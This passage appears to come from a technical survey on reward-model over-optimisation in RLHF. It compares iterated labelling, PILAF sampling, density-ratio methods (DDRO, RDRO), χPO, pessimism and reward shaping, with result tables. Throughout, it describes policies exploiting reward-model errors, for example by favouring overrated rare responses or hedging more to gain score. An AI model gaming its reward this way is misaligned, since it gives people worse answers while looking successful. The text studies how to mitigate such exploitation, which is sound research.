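where r_k is the reward model of round k. If all the reward models were the same, four rounds would equal one round with a quarter of the penalty. Iterating in this way therefore loosens the overall constraint as well as refreshing the labels, and an experiment has to separate the two effects.

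### Four rounds of preference training

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iteration with simulated labels. In each of four rounds, the latest 410-million-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and they trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against the proxy with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most variants with eight random seeds.

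The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round when labels were pooled and the policy restarted from the supervised model each time. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive at such distances under every method that restarted the policy.

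Pooling all 4,000 labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 was somewhat worse, and sampling 1,000 from all rounds was only slightly better than that. With the small proxies, averaging the successive reward models or taking their lowest score did not match pooling. With proxies of 160 million parameters, both methods came close to pooling.

The variant that used only the latest labels gives the best evidence of why iteration helps. Its reward model trained on as many labels as the first-round reward model, and its policy also restarted from the supervised model, so the policy's path was no shorter. The main difference was that a later policy had written the labelled responses. The improvement over the first round therefore suggests that iteration helps by making the labels more relevant, although this variant had only four seeds.

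The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret because the pooled model had four times as many labels, and no run gave a reward model 4,000 labels on the supervised model's responses alone. Since Gao and colleagues' proxies needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, the extra labels could explain much of the gain from pooling.

The variant closest to a chain, in which each round continued from the previous policy, did worst. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. However, its steps were not short, because the policy had already over-optimised badly in the first round. Its outputs had also become less varied, which left later rounds little room to improve. Starting each round from a blend of the last policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement, but the worst seeds still did poorly.

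### Which responses to label

If relevance matters, developers should also choose carefully which of the policy's responses people compare. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *PILAF* that drawing both responses from the current policy is not the best choice, even though the labelled responses then match the policy's distribution exactly.

The argument concerns DPO, where the policy implies a reward. Let Δ be the implied reward gap between two responses and Δ* the true gap. The gradient of the DPO loss contains σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), while the gradient of the true objective contains Δ* − Δ. When the error Δ* − Δ is small, the first is about σ′(Δ) times the second, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. A small error on a pair with a gap of 3 therefore has about 5.5 times less influence on training than an equal error on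 a pair with a gap of 0, although the true objective would weight them equally.

PILAF compensates by sampling such pairs more often. In half of the pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed slightly further from the reference policy, and the other from a version pulled slightly back towards it. Before simplifications, the scheme makes pairs with a gap of 3, relative to pairs with no gap, 5.5 times as frequent as they are under ordinary sampling. This has the same effect as applying importance weights afterwards, but without making a few labels dominate the fit.

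Feng and colleagues also derive a label's information value, which grows with the uncertainty of the outcome and with how differently the two responses depend on the model's parameters. A comparison is most useful when the responses are about equally good but differ in ways the model can learn from. PILAF spreads the information so that the parameters that matter most for the true objective are estimated most precisely, rather than simply selecting such pairs, since wide gaps make outcomes more predictable.

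They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another reward model in place of human labellers. In one experiment they collected new labels once per pass through the prompts, and in the other they did so after every training step.

| Sampling method | Reward, new labels each pass | KL (nats) | Reward, new labels each step | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
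| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the reference policy | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both experiments and the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. In the first, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling, though generating its responses takes 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. The simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the theory assumes, so human labels would be a harder test.

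In a further test, PILAF recovered from a starting policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset, reaching a higher reward with much less KL divergence than ordinary sampling. Wolf and colleagues' over-optimised policies mostly did not recover, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different outcomes to the sampling method.

The table also gives weak evidence that shorter steps help. With ordinary sampling, labelling after every step gave a much higher reward than labelling once per pass, at a lower KL. But Feng and colleagues ran these as separate experiments, not as a matched comparison. A proper test would fix the total number of labels and the starting policy, and vary only the number of labelling rounds.

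## Bounding the ratio to limit exploitation

Fresh labels make a reward model more accurate on the current policy's responses. Developers without a budget for new labels can still limit exploitation of the existing errors by keeping the ratio between the policy and the training distribution small. By the chi-squared inequality, this works even if the reward model does not become more accurate.

### A ratio with a ceiling

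The relative density ratio compares p with a mixture of p and q instead of with q alone:

w_α(x) = p(x) / [ αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x) ], where 0 < α < 1.

The mixture is never smaller than αp, so w_α cannot exceed 1/α. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues proposed w_α in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011), after proving that the accuracy of a divergence estimate based on uLSIF depends on the largest ratio. Their method solves the same kind of linear equations as uLSIF, but takes one set of averages over the mixture instead of over q.

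The ceiling removes the density chasm, because p is never more than log(1/α) nats from the mixture, or 0.69 nats at α = 0.5. It also limits training-loss hacking. In the earlier example with two uniform distributions, a memorising network minimises the relative loss at α = 0.5 by setting w = 2 on the samples from p, so the error can't grow beyond that point.

The price is that large ratios become hard to tell apart.

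| Ordinary ratio | Relative ratio, α = 0.1 | Relative ratio, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 2.00 |

If these were ratios between good and bad responses, the log ratios in the last two rows would differ by 4.6. A score gap of that size means the better response wins 99% of the time. At α = 0.5, the logs of the relative ratios differ by 0.09, which means the better response wins 52% of the time. The order is unchanged, but a small estimation error can reverse it.

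### Trimming the largest ratios

Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017), in *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, object that it is unclear how to recover the ordinary ratio from a relative one. The formula has an exact inverse, but it greatly magnifies estimation errors near the ceiling. At α = 0.5, estimating 1.997 instead of 1.998 turns a ratio of about 1,000 into 666, and an estimate of 2.001 gives a negative ratio.

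Their own method keeps the ordinary ratio and ignores the samples that inflate it. It starts from KLIEP with a log-linear model. At each step it sorts the sample from p by estimated log ratio, gives zero weight to a chosen share with the highest values, and improves the fit on the rest. The problem is convex, so the procedure can reach the global optimum. They designed the method for corrupted data, such as a few points that a hacker plants far from q.

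In the three-outcome example, the true ratios are 0.2, 1 and 5. With exact averages and a separate value for each outcome, trimming a tenth of p gives 0.22, 1.11 and 4.44. Trimming half of it gives 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6, so B and C tie. Trimming works like a cap on the ratio, and the share of data ignored sets the cap's level. Liu, Takeda and colleagues warn against trimming too much, since a very large ratio may reflect a real difference between the distributions.

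Trimming would work badly on preference records. It would drop the pairs on which the model is most confident and keep the mislabelled pairs, because their true ratios are small. The mislabelled pairs would then have more influence than before.

### Direct density ratio optimisation

*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) applies ratio estimation to the policy itself. The method, DDRO, needs only single responses that labellers marked good or bad. The good responses have density p⁺ and the bad ones p⁻, and the aim is to make the policy π equal p⁺. DDRO has no reward model and does not assume Bradley–Terry scores, so cyclic preferences are not an obstacle.

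It does assume that the reference model is a mixture of the two:

π_ref = αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻.

This holds if labellers judged the reference model's own responses and approved the same share α of them for every prompt, however easy or hard. Rearranging gives

p⁻/p⁺ = [ π_ref/p⁺ − α ] / (1 − α).

DDRO replaces p⁺ on the right with π, calls the result g, and fits it with the logistic member of the Bregman family:

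L(π) = E_{p⁺}[ log(1 + g) ] + E_{p⁻}[ log(1 + 1/g) ].

With exact averages, the loss is smallest when π = p⁺. Higuchi and Suzuki prove the method is consistent, meaning that if the model can represent p⁺, the expected squared error between π and p⁺ shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The theorem requires the model's ratios to stay within a bounded interval. Its error bound also contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the smallest probability of any preferred response. If m is one in a billion, this factor is 10¹⁸.

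Spikes in the gradient made training unstable, apparently because the loss has no upper bound. At α = 0.5, the loss on a bad response is −log(2 − π/π_ref) plus a constant, which becomes infinite as the policy's probability for that response approaches twice the reference probability. Higuchi and Suzuki therefore passed each term of the loss through log σ, which flattens large values, and the spikes disappeared.

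This stabiliser changes the objective, so the consistency theorem no longer applies. The new minimum can be worked out for α = 0.5. With exact averages it is

π = 3p⁺ − 2π_ref,

provided this is nowhere negative. The policy moves three times as far from the reference model as it should. Suppose the reference model writes three responses equally often and labellers approve of them 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. The correct p⁺ gives them probabilities of 27%, 33% and 40%, but the stabilised loss leads to 13%, 33% and 53%.

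Higuchi and Suzuki used this stabilised version in their experiments. On a dataset of unpaired good and bad labels, DDRO mostly matched or beat two other methods for such data on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) beat it by about 14 points on all four models. KTO learns from the same labels using a psychological model of gains and losses. On a second dataset, which originally came in pairs, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points.

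### The relative version

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, keep the mixture assumption but fit a different ratio. Under that assumption p⁺/π_ref is a relative density ratio, so it cannot exceed 1/α. Their method, RDRO, models it directly as π/π_ref. Writing T for log(π/π_ref), the loss is

E_{p⁺}[ (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T ] + E_{p⁻}[ (1 − α) log(1 + e^T) ].

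Its gradient is a sum over responses of the gradient of each response's log probability times a coefficient. The coefficient is (1 + α)σ(T) − 1 for a good response, which lies between −1 and α, and (1 − α)σ(T) for a bad one, which lies between 0 and 1 − α. Training raises the probability of a good response until π/π_ref reaches 1/α, and lowers it if the ratio goes higher. The limits on the coefficients apply to each response before summing, whereas ordinary gradient clipping shrinks only the sum, whose direction one extreme response may already have set.

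The table compares the coefficients at α = 0.5 for a response at its reference probability and for one whose ratio is just below the ceiling of 2.

| Method | Push up on a good response, π/π_ref = 1 | Same, π/π_ref = 1.99 | Push down on a bad response, π/π_ref = 1 | Same, π/π_ref = 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRO, original loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 199 |
| DDRO, stabilised | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
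| RDRO | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Stabilised DDRO increases the probability of a good response more strongly as the response becomes more likely, while RDRO stops increasing it. Training curves for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fit this pattern, since DDRO moved the log ratios much further from the reference than RDRO did. However, RDRO sets no lower limit on the ratio, so a response labelled bad once keeps losing probability, though more and more slowly.

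RDRO is consistent without a stabiliser. Its error bound replaces DDRO's factor of 2(1 − α)²/(α²m²μ) with 2/(αμ), where μ is a lower limit on the curvature of the Bregman function. This removes the very large 1/m² term, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. The proof treats the flexibility of π/π_ref as if it were that of π, which leaves out a factor of 1/π_ref. For the logistic loss, the theorem also requires the model's own ratios to be bounded, as DDRO's does. Squared error in probability is also a weak measure for text, because if no response has a probability above one in a million under π or p⁺, the error is below 10⁻¹² however bad the policy is.

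Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets, with three random seeds each. The first, from UltraFeedback, has one labelled response per prompt, and the second has a good and a bad response for each prompt. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Model | First dataset: KTO | DDRO | RDRO | Second dataset: KTO | DDRO | RDRO |
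|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3B | 9.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

RDRO's advantage over DDRO was clearest for the Llama models on the first dataset, and the two methods performed equally well on the second. DPO, trained on the second dataset's pairs, did better than RDRO on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models.

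KTO's poor results may be due to a learning rate that was too low. Takahashi and colleagues trained every method at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Higuchi and Suzuki had used that rate for DDRO but one ten times higher for KTO, and in their experiments KTO won on AlpacaEval.

The mixture assumption is also doubtful here. UltraFeedback is older than the models in the experiment, so its responses cannot have come from them. RDRO's results changed little across values of α, which suggests that the method tolerates some error in the assumption. However, no experiment used labels on the reference model's own responses.

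### Matching good responses or maximising reward

Even if every assumption holds, converging to p⁺ does not maximise reward. A developer could sample from p⁺ without any training, by drawing responses from the reference model until a labeller approved of one. In the example with approval rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, labellers approve of 51.3% of responses from p⁺, compared with 50% from the reference model. A policy that always wrote the best response would get 60% approval. The overshooting policy of stabilised DDRO gets 54%, so in this example losing the guarantee raises the reward.

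The modest goal also limits the damage from wrong labels. If labellers approve of padded answers, p⁺ contains more of them, but no response becomes more than 1/α times as common as before. At α = 0.5, the policy stays within 0.69 nats of the reference, and the worst-case multiplier on errors is at most 1.41. RDRO caps the gain from error but doesn't make the labels more accurate. The cap applies to the target distribution, so a network trained on a finite sample may still give too much probability to responses that nobody labelled.

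### Penalising large ratios

A developer who does want to maximise reward can replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly to large ratios. In their paper on KL regularisation, Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which maximises

E_π[ r ] − β · [ ½χ²(π‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_ref) ].

The chi-squared term does the main work. On its own it can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the link between policy and reward breaks down, and the KL term prevents this. At the optimum,

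r(x, y) = β · φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z.

For DPO, φ(z) is log z, so turning DPO into χPO requires changing little more than one line of code. χPO also clips the implied reward gap within each pair, so a pair with a very large gap stops affecting training.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-penalised policy can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(R/β). With the mixed penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

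The three-response example of over-optimisation shows the effect. In that example, the reward model badly overrates the rare response C. The table compares policies that reach the same mean proxy reward under the two penalties.

| Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward, KL penalty | Mean true reward, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 1.77 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

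The mixed penalty allows a higher peak and delays the fall because it discourages making a rare response common. It doesn't prevent the fall, since the reward model's error on C is unchanged. Huang and colleagues describe DPO and χPO as fitting the same reward model and then turning it into different policies.

The guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match. With n labelled pairs, the shortfall in true reward relative to any comparison policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model that can represent the optimal policy, and a β tuned to C. The bound also contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it shows how the error scales but is far too loose for calculating how many labels are enough.

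They also construct a case in which DPO fails for every β. On one prompt, a safe response has a reward of ½, and two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0. Each rare response has a reference probability of 1/(2n), so the labels may well cover neither and not show which one is good. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.054, DPO can put about half of its probability on the bad one. A larger β prevents this but keeps the policy too close to the reference policy on a second prompt, where the best response is only slightly better than the rest. With χPO and β = 0.01, the bad response's probability is at most 0.5%.

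In tests on summarisation, χPO mostly protected against bad settings.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the usual setting (first row) is within the noise. χPO also lost more than eight points over four passes at β = 0.05, so the penalty did not stop the policy from overfitting.

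### Pessimism about missing labels

The pessimistic method from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* does change the scores. Liu and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r) },

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss, η sets the degree of pessimism, and the baseline is a set of well-covered responses, such as the preferred ones in the data. The minimum hardly moves scores that many labels support, but it can give an unlabelled response a very low score.

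If the maximum and minimum can change places, the policy identity solves the inner problem and leaves the DPO loss plus

−ηβ · E_base[ log π(y|x) ],

an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline responses. This is the imitation term in their practical method. In Liu and colleagues' runs, DPO steadily reduced the probability of the preferred responses, and the supervised term made the fall much smaller. Changing β could not have had the same effect on an individual pair, because β only scales the pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes its direction.

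GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to DPO's 56% of the time in one series of models and 54% in another. Each comparison used 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result is convincing alone. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were 23.3% versus 21.2% for DPO in the first series, and 15.5% versus 15.4% in the second.

Pessimism need not lower the average error, since it replaces overestimates with underestimates. Underestimates are safer, because optimisation moves the policy towards overrated responses and away from underrated ones. However, the policy will miss an excellent response if no labels support it.

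### Clipped and squashed rewards

Developers can also leave the training method alone and limit the reward itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the score with

(1/M) · Σ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_m) ),

where y₁ to y_M are reference responses to the same prompt. This is the reward model's estimate of how often y would beat a reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is also closely related to the relative density ratio: at α = 0.5, w_α is exactly 2σ(log w). Squashing a reward and bounding a ratio are therefore the same operation here, with the same loss of detail at the top. A response that scores 5 points above a single reference response gets 0.993, and one that scores 8 points above it gets 0.9997.

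In the three-response example, the best mean true reward that a KL-penalised policy can reach is 0.49 with raw scores and 0.57 with squashed ones. If C's mistaken score were 300 instead of 3, any optimisation of the raw scores would lower the mean true reward below its starting value of 0.39, while the best result with squashed scores would still be 0.53. Squashing therefore limits the harm a large error can do, but it does not change the ranking. Best-of-n sampling therefore gives the same results with raw and squashed scores, and a policy with a weak enough KL penalty still ends up producing C.

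Clipping low rewards stops a few extreme penalties from dominating training, but it does not limit exploitation, which comes from overrated responses. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents with a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the benchmark LongBench v2 from 36.2 to 37.0, with gains in all five subsets.

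*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) removes small score differences instead of large ones, by grouping responses into classes that share a reward. This can lower the error itself. If two responses are equally good but the one with more hedging scores slightly higher, giving them the same reward removes the incentive to hedge. If one is better, the grouping discards correct information. On a prompt from a test of instruction following, a policy trained on the raw reward hedged excessively, while one trained on the grouped reward hedged less and gave a sensible answer. Across several reward models, grouping made the scores less likely to separate equivalent responses, but modestly worse at telling different ones apart. The thresholds came from only 13 handwritten prompts, so it is uncertain how well they would work on other tasks.
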